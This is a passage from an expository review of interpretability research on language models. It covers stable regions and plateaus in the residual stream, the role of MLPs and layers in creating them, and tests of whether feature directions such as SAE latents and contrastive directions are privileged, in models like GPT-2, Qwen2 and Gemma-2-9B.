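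All of these perturbations follow difference directions, so they also remove the base activation. With fixed steps, a closer target removes it faster, which makes the model appear more sensitive to that target. With relative steps, each step removes the same share of the base whatever the target, so the remaining differences must come from what the perturbation adds. Sums of latents still cause an earlier change than covariance-matched vectors do when measured with relative steps, which suggests that latents capture something about the model beyond the covariance.

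The experiment can't show that the latents are sensitive directions by themselves, because in every case the change happens only after about half of the base activation has been removed. A fairer test would use the difference between two synthetic activations, like the mixtures of Lee and Heimersheim. Using difference directions therefore weakens the evidence about sensitivity, especially the claim that the structured targets are better than the simpler ones.

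The evidence from plateaus is stronger. Giglemiani and colleagues also started from the synthetic activations and moved toward covariance-matched vectors. Plateaus were strongest around real activations. They were about as weak around structured activations as around covariance-matched vectors, and weaker still around frequency-matched activations. Removing the base doesn't explain this result as easily, because all the perturbations led toward the same kind of target.

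SAE reconstruction errors don't explain it either. When Giglemiani and colleagues passed real activations through the SAE, the reconstructions still had plateaus. When used as targets, the reconstructions produced the steepest change at step 41.5, compared with 41.1 for the originals. So a sum of latents can have a plateau if it contains the right latents in the right combination.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the error-correction theory. In the networks that Hänni and colleagues describe, rounding works for almost any small set of features, whether or not they normally occur together. If SAE latents were the model's features and GPT-2 corrected errors in this way, most new combinations of latents should have plateaus too. Either the latents don't correspond closely enough to the features, or the plateaus depend on combinations that occur in real text. The second possibility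 fits Chan's argument that a model's outputs need to be stable only for activations that normally occur.

The structured activations don't show which of these is right, because they are still quite unlike real ones. The method controls each latent's cosine with the strongest latent but not with the others, and the resulting distribution of cosines doesn't closely match that of real activations. The method also doesn't account for which latents tend to be active together, so it may combine latents that would never appear in the same text.

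## From late 2024 to 2025: how large the stable regions are and which layers create them

In September 2024, several of the researchers who ran the experiments with synthetic activations published *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a study of paths between two real activations in larger models. They report that such a path typically begins on one plateau and ends on another, with a single sharp jump in between. They call these plateaus stable regions.

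### From one real activation to another

Janiak and colleagues took two prompts and recorded their activations A and B at the last token, just after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, substituting

A + α(B − A)

for A, with 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value they measured d(α), the L2 distance between the activation after the last layer and the one from the unaltered run. Dividing by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1 for every pair of prompts.

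They measured the sharpness of a jump by the maximum slope of this curve. The average slope is always 1, so the maximum is 1 for a straight line and greater for any other curve. At a slope of 10, the output changes fast enough to cover the whole distance in a tenth of the path. In Qwen2-0.5B, the maximum slope was below 1.2 for some pairs of prompts and above 10 for others.

B − A is a difference direction, so the path removes the base activation while adding the target. That would be a flaw in a test of whether the direction is special, but this method tests how the output changes between the two activations. Two other features matter more. First, dividing by d(1) hides the size of the total change, so a straight curve could mean that both activations lie in one region or that the model has no regions. Second, the earlier tokens still come from the first prompt. If the prompts are unrelated,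 the end of the path combines the second prompt's last-token activation with the first prompt's context, and the model's prediction there may not match its prediction for the second prompt.

### How the regions develop in training

For the main experiment, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. They tested two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The jumps were sharper in the larger models of each family.

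OLMo's developers also released checkpoints from training, so Janiak and colleagues could follow the curves from the beginning. With random initial weights, the curves were close to straight lines. They became sharper during training, and the sharpening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. The models therefore learn the plateaus during training rather than getting them from the transformer architecture alone.

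A typical curve could become sharper because more pairs of activations lie in different regions or because the boundaries themselves become narrower. Janiak and colleagues looked for the second effect on a plane through three real activations in OLMo-7B. They colored each point red, green or blue according to how close the model's output was to its output for each of the three activations. Early in training the colors blended smoothly. Later there were patches of solid color, and the borders between them narrowed as training continued. This is evidence of sharper boundaries on one plane, but the picture can't show whether the number of regions also grew.

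Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain why. Preliminary tests suggested that the effect also occurs if one changes the activation at a later layer.

### Polytopes and stable regions

Researchers had already divided activation space into regions in another way, based on which neurons are active. Consider an MLP whose neurons use the ReLU function:

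y = Σₖ vₖ ReLU(wₖ · x + bₖ)

Neuron k is off if wₖ · x + bₖ is negative and on if it is positive. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary that cuts the space in two. Two neurons can divide the space into four pieces, and more neurons divide it further. Each piece is a convex shape called a polytope. Within a polytope no neuron switches on or off, so the output is a linear function of x plus a constant. Neurons in later layers also divide the space, but their boundaries bend where they meet those of earlier layers.

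In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) identify each polytope by its spline code, a list with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The number of entries that differ between two activations' codes therefore measures how many boundaries lie between them.

Crossing a single boundary usually has little effect. The neuron's contribution is zero at the boundary, so the output doesn't jump. Only the output's rate of change differs, by the matrix vₖwₖᵀ, which is one neuron's share of the layer's total response. Black and colleagues therefore expected neighboring polytopes to act alike, and suggested that a feature might correspond to a group of nearby polytopes that transform activations in similar ways. A stable region would be a group of this kind in which the combined response is weak.

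To compare the sizes of polytopes and stable regions, Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had opposite signs at the two ends of the path. A gate in these models acts roughly like a ReLU, but it opens smoothly, so the polytope boundaries it creates are only approximate. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates changed sign while the output jumped once. If a path crosses many polytope boundaries but only one stable-region boundary, the stable regions must be much larger than the polytopes.

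The count is a weak lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed, because it leaves out every other layer and misses any gate that switches twice. It also doesn't show where along the path the gates switch. The last layer's input changes most at the jump, so many of the gates may switch there, and the plateaus would then contain fewer polytopes than the total suggests. In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim counted the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large whose output changed sign at each step of a path, and divided by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This density rose only moderately at the jump, which implies that neurons also switch on the plateaus.

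Training also affects stable regions and polytopes differently. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that the number of polytopes a line crosses in the input space of a randomly initialized network is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. This is far below the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially. They then trained small ReLU networks to recognize handwritten digits. The number of polytopes along a line started close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training, and then rose again. An untrained network already has about as many polytopes as a trained one, whereas the untrained OLMo models had no visible stable regions.

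Training must therefore change how the effects of individual neurons add up. Suppose a path crosses 1,000 boundaries and each changes the slope of the output by 0.1. If the changes are up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the slope typically changes by about 3 in total. If they all go in the same direction, it changes by 100. A sharp jump could arise where many neurons with similar effects switch close together, even if the number of boundaries stays the same.

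### Do the regions follow meaning?

Janiak and colleagues suspected that prompts with similar meanings share a region. They first compared three similar and three dissimilar pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair differed only in their last word. One similar pair ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and another in "breathtaking" and "spectacular". The curves for the similar pairs were nearly straight, while those for the dissimilar pairs had two flat parts with a jump between them. For the dissimilar pairs, the model's preference for one prompt's top prediction over the other's changed in much the same way.

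Some of these labels are hard to justify by meaning alone. One of the dissimilar pairs is "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". The two mean nearly the same thing, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a period after "him". One of the similar pairs has students flipping "through pages of" in one prompt and "through pages in" in the other, which are different grammatical constructions. The idea that regions separate different next-token predictions fits the six examples at least as well as the idea that they separate meanings.

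A larger analysis used randomly chosen pairs of passages. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with one above 10 ended in different tokens. The second result is not very informative, because two random passages usually end in different tokens anyway. In most of the published steep-slope examples, one passage ends in a line break and the other in a word.

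The first observation is more informative, but it concerns tokens rather than meaning. A passage ending in "And when the" and another ending in "how much I am in the" gave an almost straight curve, although they share little except the final "the". After only one layer, the activation probably still represents mainly the token. Since the rest of the context also stays fixed, replacing the activation for "the" with one from another passage might change very little.

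A clearer test would pair the same word in different senses and different words with the same sense, then repeat the comparison at later layers, where activations contain more of the context. The mist–dust and breathtaking–spectacular pairs do part of this, but there are only two. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that more capable models distinguish even similar prompts more precisely. If so, regions become more specific as models improve, which again suggests that they correspond more to predictions than to broad categories of meaning.

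Polytopes are also weakly related to categories. Black and colleagues measured the density of polytope boundaries between activations in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by counting differing spline-code entries per unit of distance. The density was slightly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference was statistically clear in the trained network, grew toward the output, and was absent in an untrained network. But when they scaled up an activation until the predicted class changed, the change often happened where boundaries were sparse. Dense boundaries are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in the output.

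### The plateaus build up layer by layer

Shinkle and Heimersheim investigated which parts of a model create the plateaus. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. Replacing the first prompt's last-token activation with the second's reproduces the second prompt's run exactly, so both ends of the path are activations the model produces on actual prompts.

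They rotated the activation from one prompt's value to the other's and let its length change at a constant rate. Let x be the resulting activation at some later layer, and let A and B now be the activations that the two unaltered prompts produce there. Their measure is the relative distance

|x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

The value is 0 if x equals A and 1 if x equals B. If x moves from A to B in a straight line at constant speed, the value rises linearly. A detour away from that line pushes the value toward one half, so the curve rises earlier near A. A long flat start is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of such a detour.

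For some pairs, the relative distance stayed near 0 for much of the path, then rose abruptly to nearly 1 and stayed there. Other pairs gave fairly straight curves, which Shinkle and Heimersheim used for comparison.

The plateaus form over multiple layers. When Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the relative distance after each successive layer, the flat parts became flatter and the jump steeper. When they always measured at the last layer and changed the activation at different depths, earlier changes led to sharper plateaus. Both results could reflect either the number of layers in between or the position of those layers in the model. To separate these explanations, they kept the number of layers between change and measurement fixed and moved both points through the model together. More layers in between gave a sharper jump at any depth, though early layers sharpened it more than late ones.

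A simple function illustrates how small effects can accumulate:

f(t) = 3t² − 2t³

It leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other value between 0 and 1 toward the nearer end. The table gives the result of applying it repeatedly.

| Starting value | After one application | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 |
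| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.664 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.960 |

After three applications, the gap between 0.1 and 0.3 has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.04, while the gap between 0.45 and 0.55 has more than tripled. Each application multiplies the slope at the midpoint by 1.5, so six applications raise it above 10. This is an analogy and was not fitted to GPT-2, where activations are vectors, different layers compute different functions, and their boundaries may not lie in the same place.

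In Qwen2-0.5B, 23 layers follow the point where Janiak and colleagues changed the activation. If each of these layers stretched the area around the boundary by only about 10.5%, together they would give a slope of 10.

Accumulation over layers could also explain part of the sharpening with model size, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. It can't explain any difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers. It also can't explain why the jumps sharpen during training, because the number of layers doesn't change.

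### Attention, MLPs and normalization

Attention heads and MLPs are both nonlinear, so either could create a plateau. To separate their effects, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of one kind of component in every layer at its average over all steps of the path, so that only the other kind responded to the changing activation.

Freezing the attention outputs had little effect on the plateaus, but freezing the MLP outputs removed them. In these examples, a plateau therefore forms only if the MLPs respond to the change in the residual stream, and their response is enough to produce most of the plateau.

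This outcome was not guaranteed, because attention could also have produced plateaus. An attention head gives every token a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and moving along the path raises the second token's score from 8 below the first's to 8 above it. The second token's weight stays near 0 while its score is well below the first's, rises quickly as the scores cross, and then stays near 1. One reader nevertheless thought the outcome was obvious, arguing that attention only compares tokens and passes information between them, whereas an MLP's nonlinearity acts on the features within a token.

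| Position on the path | Difference in score | Weight of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −8 | 0.03% |
| One quarter | −4 | 1.8% |
| Halfway | 0 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 4 | 98.2% |
| End | 8 | 99.97% |

The attention score changes at a constant rate, but the head's output stays almost constant, switches near the middle, and then stays almost constant again. Shinkle made this argument in reply to the reader and added that a token also attends to itself. In that case, the change affects both vectors that attention multiplies to get the score, so the score no longer changes at a constant rate. The freezing experiment was needed to find out whether such effects matter in GPT-2 Large.

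The result of the freezing experiment may not hold for every prompt, because freezing a component shows what it does on a particular path, and some changes of the last word might redirect attention more than those in the examples. The experiment also doesn't identify particular MLPs, because it froze the MLPs in all layers at once. Together with the layer-by-layer measurements, it suggests that many MLPs each contribute a little.

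GPT-2 also applies LayerNorm before each attention block and each MLP. It rescales the incoming vector to a standard size, which could in principle sharpen a jump. If the vector becomes shorter in the middle of the path, the same small step changes its direction more, and rescaling preserves that change.

Activations are shorter in the middle of a straight path between two activations, so their direction changes faster there, but this effect is small at the starting layer. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.42, the midpoint is 16% shorter than the ends, and the direction there changes only 12% faster than it does on average. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided this shortening at the starting layer by using a rotation instead of a straight path, but they found that activations in later layers became shorter near the boundary.

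They therefore repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The curves were almost identical, so LayerNorm is not necessary for plateaus, although it may still contribute to them in models that have it. The fine-tuned model started from weights trained with LayerNorm, and other parts of the network may have taken over any role LayerNorm had. A model trained without normalization from the start would be a stronger test.

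### High sensitivity at the boundary

If the MLPs create the jump, they should respond more strongly to small changes near the boundary than on the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested this by computing the Jacobian of each MLP's output with respect to its input. They measured the Jacobian's size by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm peaked at the boundary, broadly in early layers and more narrowly in later ones.

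The narrowing could happen even if the sensitive area itself stays the same size. The steps of the path are evenly spaced at first, but each layer pulls most of them toward the two ends, so fewer remain near the boundary in later layers. The same area then covers a smaller part of the path.

The Frobenius norm also combines the response to changes in every direction, including many that the path never takes. Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that multiplying the Jacobian by the direction in which the activation is moving would be a more direct measure. The peak is good evidence that the MLPs are generally more responsive at the boundary, but it doesn't show how much of the jump this accounts for.

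Image classifiers show a related pattern. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured how much a network enlarges a small patch of its input space when it converts inputs into hidden representations. With J now the Jacobian of that conversion, the enlargement is

√det(JᵀJ)

where det is the determinant. In very wide networks with random weights, the enlargement depends only on the length of the input and has nothing to do with the classes. After training, it was largest near the boundaries between classes and smaller near the training examples. In a deep network trained on small color photographs, the contrast grew from the first block of layers to the last, much as the plateaus in GPT-2 Large sharpen with depth.

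The trained network also magnified areas near boundaries that it had put in the wrong place, but not areas between correctly classified images of the same class, so the magnification follows the network's own decisions. This may explain the sharp boundaries between stable regions. Predicting the next token is also classification, and a model that must give different predictions for two nearby activations has to spread them apart somewhere.

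The comparison has limits. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied simple tasks or thin slices through the space of images, not language models. They also measured how a network changes the area of a small patch, which differs from the Frobenius norm. If a network stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and shrinks another by the same factor, the area stays the same, but the Frobenius norm rises from 1.41 to 2.06. A boundary that stretches activations in one direction and compresses them in others could therefore be visible in one measure and not in the other. The effect also depended on the training method. It still appeared with one of the two methods they tried that learn from images without class labels, but the other showed no clear pattern.

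### Layers that cancel the previous layer

Later layers can remove a perturbation from the residual stream only by adding its opposite. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers partly counteract each other's updates even without a perturbation, in five of seven families of language models.

They calculated the cosine between the updates of different layers, where a layer's update is everything its attention heads and MLP add to the stream. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average cosine between adjacent layers was around −0.2, and for some pairs of layers it was as low as −0.4. If two updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

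Like stable regions, this correction develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. The MLPs seem to do most of the correcting. Their updates opposed those of the previous layer's MLP and of the attention heads just before them, while the updates of attention heads in different layers tended to align.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's update from zero to double its normal strength and measured the next layer's response. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the strength of the update. So the next layer reacts to the update, and the negative cosine isn't just a side effect of something else that influences both layers.

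The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated a layer's linear response to small changes in its input and split it into perpendicular directions. If the layer adds λ times a change along one of these directions, then the change Δ becomes

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

and λ = −1 cancels it completely. Among the directions that made up most of the previous update, many values of λ were near −1 and others were near 0.5. The layer thus removes some parts of the update and strengthens others. Where adjacent layers didn't oppose each other, most values were near 0.

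Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for hundred, thousand and million, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They didn't test this explanation directly.

This correction probably does not cause the plateaus. A layer that cancels a fixed share of every perturbation lowers the response curve but leaves it straight, whereas a plateau requires that share to depend on the perturbation's size. The share could vary if the correction has a limit, and Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction begins to weaken once the previous update is more than twice its normal size. But a jump as steep as the one in Qwen2-0.5B also requires something to amplify the change. If a layer cancelled 90% of a perturbation up to the middle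 of the path and nothing beyond that, the maximum slope relative to the total change would be only about 1.8, compared with values above 10 in Qwen2-0.5B.

The two effects also don't always occur in the same models. GPT-2 and Phi models have plateaus, but Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the correction in either family. They found it in Gemma, where Janiak and colleagues didn't see the usual stable regions. Plateaus can therefore form without this kind of correction, and the correction doesn't reliably produce them. It may still contribute to plateaus in families such as OLMo and Qwen2, which show both effects, but no one has tested whether reducing the correction in those models weakens the plateaus.

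## June 2026: testing whether feature directions are privileged

By the end of 2025, researchers knew that plateaus develop during training and depend on the MLPs. The theory of computation in superposition predicts that a perturbation along one feature leaves the plateau sooner than an equally large perturbation spread over several, but researchers didn't know whether this was true. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the predicted behavior feature-specific error correction. In June 2026, they tested for it by comparing single directions with mixtures of two.

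### A first attempt with raw sensitivity

An earlier report from the same project, *Finding features in transformers*, compared how soon moving in different directions breaks the plateau. It used directions for three contrasts: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Each direction was the difference between the average activations of two sets of thirty matched prompts. The researchers then took ten other prompts from one side of a contrast and rotated their activations toward the other side.

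In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, these directions changed the late activations at much smaller angles than SAE latents or differences between random activations did. When the researchers steered Qwen3 from English to Mandarin, the share of Mandarin tokens in its output peaked at about 80%, at an angle of about 20 degrees. The response curve peaked at nearly the same angle.

This comparison has a weakness that Lee and Heimersheim found in the July 2024 experiment. Moving an English activation toward Mandarin also removes what makes it English, while moving it along the difference between two unrelated activations doesn't systematically remove anything. Rotation controls for the length of the activation but not for the loss of a particular feature.

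Directions that aren't features can also be highly sensitive. Any network responds more strongly to some directions than to others, and a mixture of two sensitive directions may be as sensitive as either alone. The June experiment therefore compares each direction with mixtures that include it.

### Finding the edge of the plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran their main experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model. At layer 2, they rotated the last-token activations of 30 five-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. For each angle α and direction d, they measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer and took the median over the 30 passages, written L(α; d). The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which L exceeds a threshold T.

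They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions d₁ and d₂:

T = ½ min( max L(α; d₁), max L(α; d₂) )

For example, if one curve peaks at 300 and the other at 200, the threshold is 100. Basing the threshold on the lower peak guarantees that both directions reach it.

To mix the two directions, they first made them perpendicular to the base activation and to each other. They then rotated the activation toward

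d(φ) = cos φ d₁ + sin φ d₂

This vector has length 1 for every mixing angle φ. It equals d₁ at 0 degrees, contains equal amounts of d₁ and d₂ at 45 degrees, and equals d₂ at 90 degrees. Measuring the plateau-breaking angle at many values of φ traces the edge of the plateau between the two directions.

In one example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim combine a direction for wealth with one for gender. Given a prompt about meeting someone, Gemma described a poor person after a rotation toward poverty, a woman after a rotation toward female, and a homeless woman after a rotation toward the mixture. The mixture's effect was interpretable, but they note that interpretable steering doesn't prove that a direction is one of the model's features.

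### From plateau-breaking angles to an exponent

They model the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F( Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ )

Here fᵢ is a unit direction, wᵢ is its sensitivity, and F is a function that turns the sum into a response. F determines the shape of the response curve, including how flat the plateau is and how sharply it ends. The exponent p describes how contributions from different directions combine, so a model could have a very flat plateau with a sharp edge and still have p = 2.

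Suppose only d₁ and d₂ contribute to the sum. A rotation by α moves the activation |a| sin α along d(φ), plus some distance along the base activation a, which doesn't matter here because both directions are perpendicular to a. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches some fixed value ξ. If d₁ alone breaks it at α₁, then w₁ |a|ᵖ sinᵖ α₁ = ξ, and the same holds for d₂ and α₂. Putting these weights back into the model gives

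(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where α is the plateau-breaking angle for the mixture. If x and y stand for the two fractions, this is xᵖ + yᵖ = 1, the equation of a superellipse. It is a circle for p = 2 and bulges outward toward a square as p increases. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes the difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p depends only on how their mixtures compare with them.

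Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the p that best fit the measured edge. For wealth and gender, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% away from the fitted curve.

For two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives a simple rule for the even mixture:

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁

| Exponent p | Extra distance for the even mixture (in the sine) | Its breaking angle if each direction alone needs 30° |
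|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 5% | 31.5° |
| 3.4 | 15% | 35.2° |
| No upper limit | 41% | 45.0° |

In the last row, each direction has its own threshold, independent of the other, so the perturbation has to grow until one component reaches its threshold. At p = 2.3 the model is far from this limit and is only slightly more sensitive to single directions than to mixtures of them.

### Why an exponent of 2 can't favor every feature

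For p = 2, the sum in the response model is a quadratic form:

Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ · v)² = vᵀAv, where A = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ

The matrix A has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the activation has dimensions. If all its eigenvalues are equal, the model responds equally to every direction. If they differ, some mixtures of features with high eigenvalues produce a larger response than the features with the lowest eigenvalues. Either way, the features can't all stand out from the other directions.

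The table shows the effect of p for 24,600 random feature directions in 768 dimensions, as in the earlier examples for GPT-2 small, all with a weight of 1. It gives the value of the sum for a perturbation of length 1, and how much longer a random perturbation must be than one along a feature to produce the same response.

| p | Along a feature | Along a random direction | Extra length for the random direction |
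|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 2% |
| 2.3 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 3% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 73% |

A perturbation along a feature contributes 1 through that feature and a little through each of the others. For p = 2, these small contributions add up to 32, so the feature's own contribution makes little difference to the total. The most sensitive direction in this example is a mixture of many features and would give about 44. A higher exponent reduces small contributions much more than large ones. A projection of 0.036 contributes about 0.0013 when squared but less than 0.000002 when raised to the fourth power.

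Small contributions from many other features can add up and distort the fit. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that features other than the two being tested contribute very little, because features in superposition are nearly perpendicular. In the same example with p = 3, however, an even mixture of two features gives about 2.55, compared with 2.84 for one feature, so the mixture has to be only about 4% longer to match. A fit to the two directions would then return an exponent of about 2.2 instead of 3. If Gemma has this many features of similar weight, the fitted exponent is lower than the real one.

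### Candidate features and controls

No one knows the true features of Gemma, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate. The main ones are contrastive directions, built from P pairs of prompts that differ in one concept:

d = (1/P) Σᵢ [a(sᵢ⁺) − a(sᵢ⁻)]

Here a(s) is the last-token activation for prompt s. One pair for gender is "He ran home" and "She ran home". The concept contributes to every difference in the same way, so averaging preserves it. Unrelated effects vary from pair to pair, so averaging 30 pairs reduces them by a factor of about 5.5.

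The study used 33 contrastive directions, each made from at least 30 pairs of prompts. Fourteen were for concepts such as age, honesty, refusal and verb tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. A language model wrote the prompts and people checked them.

The second kind of candidate was the 33 SAE latents most active across 10,000 FineWeb passages. They came from a public SAE for layer 2 with about 16,000 latents. The third kind was directions found with MELBO, which searches for vectors with a large effect on later layers.

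For comparison, they used isotropic random directions and the top principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which activations vary most. They also used random-difference directions, which they made with the same formula as the contrastive ones but from 30 randomly paired FineWeb activations.

The random-difference directions are the strictest control. An isotropic direction differs from a contrastive one in many ways, including how much activations normally vary along it. A principal component lies where activations vary a lot, but it isn't an average of differences. A random-difference direction is an average of differences and inherits the covariance of real activations, like the mixtures in Lee and Heimersheim's experiment. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, it lacks only the shared concept. But an average of 30 unrelated differences is also likely to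 contain many weak features instead of a few strong ones. It therefore represents diffuse noise well, but doesn't control for a direction concentrated on a few features without corresponding to a concept.

Making two directions perpendicular distorts them if they overlap, so the test used only pairs whose cosine was below 0.1 in absolute value. This left 318 of the 528 contrastive pairs and 710 of the 780 random-difference pairs. Exclusions were especially common among pairs of natural languages, whose directions all start from the same English prompts.

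### The exponents in Gemma-2-9B

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |

The intervals come from resampling directions instead of pairs. This is appropriate because each direction occurs in many pairs, so the 318 pairs provide much less evidence than 318 independent pairs would.

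The contrastive directions have a clearly higher mean exponent than all the controls. Under the rule for equally sensitive directions, this exponent implies that an even mixture needs about 6% more distance than a single direction, compared with less than 1% for random-difference directions. The SAE latents are also above the controls, though their interval comes close to two of the controls.

The evidence from MELBO is weaker because its interval barely excludes 2 and overlaps with those of all three controls. MELBO also selects directions for their large effect. A direction with a larger effect than its neighbors will tend to have a larger effect than its mixtures too, so a high exponent is partly a result of the selection. A high exponent would still show that the response isn't quadratic, but it is weaker evidence about whether feature directions are privileged.

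The SAE result can be consistent with the earlier report, in which SAE latents broke the plateau no sooner than random directions did. That report took this as evidence against SAEs finding the model's true features. The exponent doesn't measure how sensitive each direction is, so two latents could each need as large a rotation as random directions do, while a mixture of the two needs a larger one. The two experiments also chose latents differently. The first mainly used latents that were active on the prompt being changed, while the second used those that were most active in a broad sample of text.

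All of these values describe the median response over 30 passages. Sensitivity varies with context, so the plateau around any one activation may have a different shape.

### Other models and settings

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the contrastive measurement in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families. In other variations, they perturbed later layers and other token positions, measured the response at earlier layers, and used straight moves instead of rotations. They also replaced L2 distance with cosine distance or KL divergence, halved and doubled the threshold, and took passages from English and Chinese Wikipedia and from a collection of code.

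The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in every case, and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. So the result doesn't depend on KL, whose curve can look like a plateau for reasons unrelated to later layers. But these checks cover only contrastive directions. The comparison with SAE latents comes only from Gemma, and the evidence that controls have an exponent near 2 comes from the main setting.

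In another test, they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions toward random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. One would expect this if the contrastive directions lie close to privileged directions, although the test can't show how close they are.

### A toy model with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a small network whose true features are known. The network comes from *A tale of three theories*, a January 2026 report by Dmitry Vaintrob, who co-wrote the 2024 theory papers. The network's input is a long list of numbers in which two or three entries are 1 and the rest are 0, with random noise added to each entry. The network has to recover the original list using a hidden layer with fewer neurons than the list has entries.

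Each entry is a feature, so the network must handle more features than it has neurons. With ordinary squared error, the network could get a low loss by returning almost all zeros, because nearly all the correct values are 0. Vaintrob therefore used a loss that gives more weight to the few active entries.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't train all the weights as Vaintrob had. They used a fixed random matrix E with entries −1, 0 and 1, and computed

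y = c₂ Eᵀ tanh³(c₁ E x)

where x is the noisy input and y the output. They tuned the two scale factors c₁ and c₂ and the share of zeros in E. The hidden layer had 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. With two features active in the base input, they then perturbed it along pairs of inactive ones.

For the true feature directions, the median exponent was between 3 and 3.4. In an example with 8,192 features, two individual features broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3. An even mixture of the two broke it at 4.70, and a typical random direction broke it at 5.93. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions away from the true features, the exponent fell toward 2, as it had in Gemma.

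The exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features. Contrastive directions are probably imperfect approximations of Gemma's features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider the exponent of about 2.3 measured along these directions a likely lower bound.

The real value might be higher, but how much higher depends on how closely Gemma resembles the toy model, and the two differ greatly. The toy model has yes-or-no features, a single hidden layer and built-in error correction. For small inputs, tanh³(x) is close to x³, so halving a neuron's input cuts its output to about an eighth. The toy model's exponent was highest with the most features per neuron, whereas in the response model with a fixed p, more features would push the fitted exponent toward 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values and treat the toy model mainly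 as a check of their method.

It is also unclear whether a network would learn such error correction by itself. *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition* (2026) describes a network that learned to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons when researchers trained it to minimize the fourth power of its errors. The network assigned each function a small, partly shared set of neurons, much as in the codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. Because the network has only one hidden layer, this result can't show whether a deeper network would learn to correct errors between steps of a computation.

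### What else could produce an exponent above 2

An exponent above 2 doesn't require superposition. Suppose a model has only as many features as dimensions, all perpendicular, and each feature has its own threshold. Two features just below their thresholds would have no effect, although one feature with their combined length might. This model would be more sensitive to single features than to mixtures, even though it has no interference to correct.

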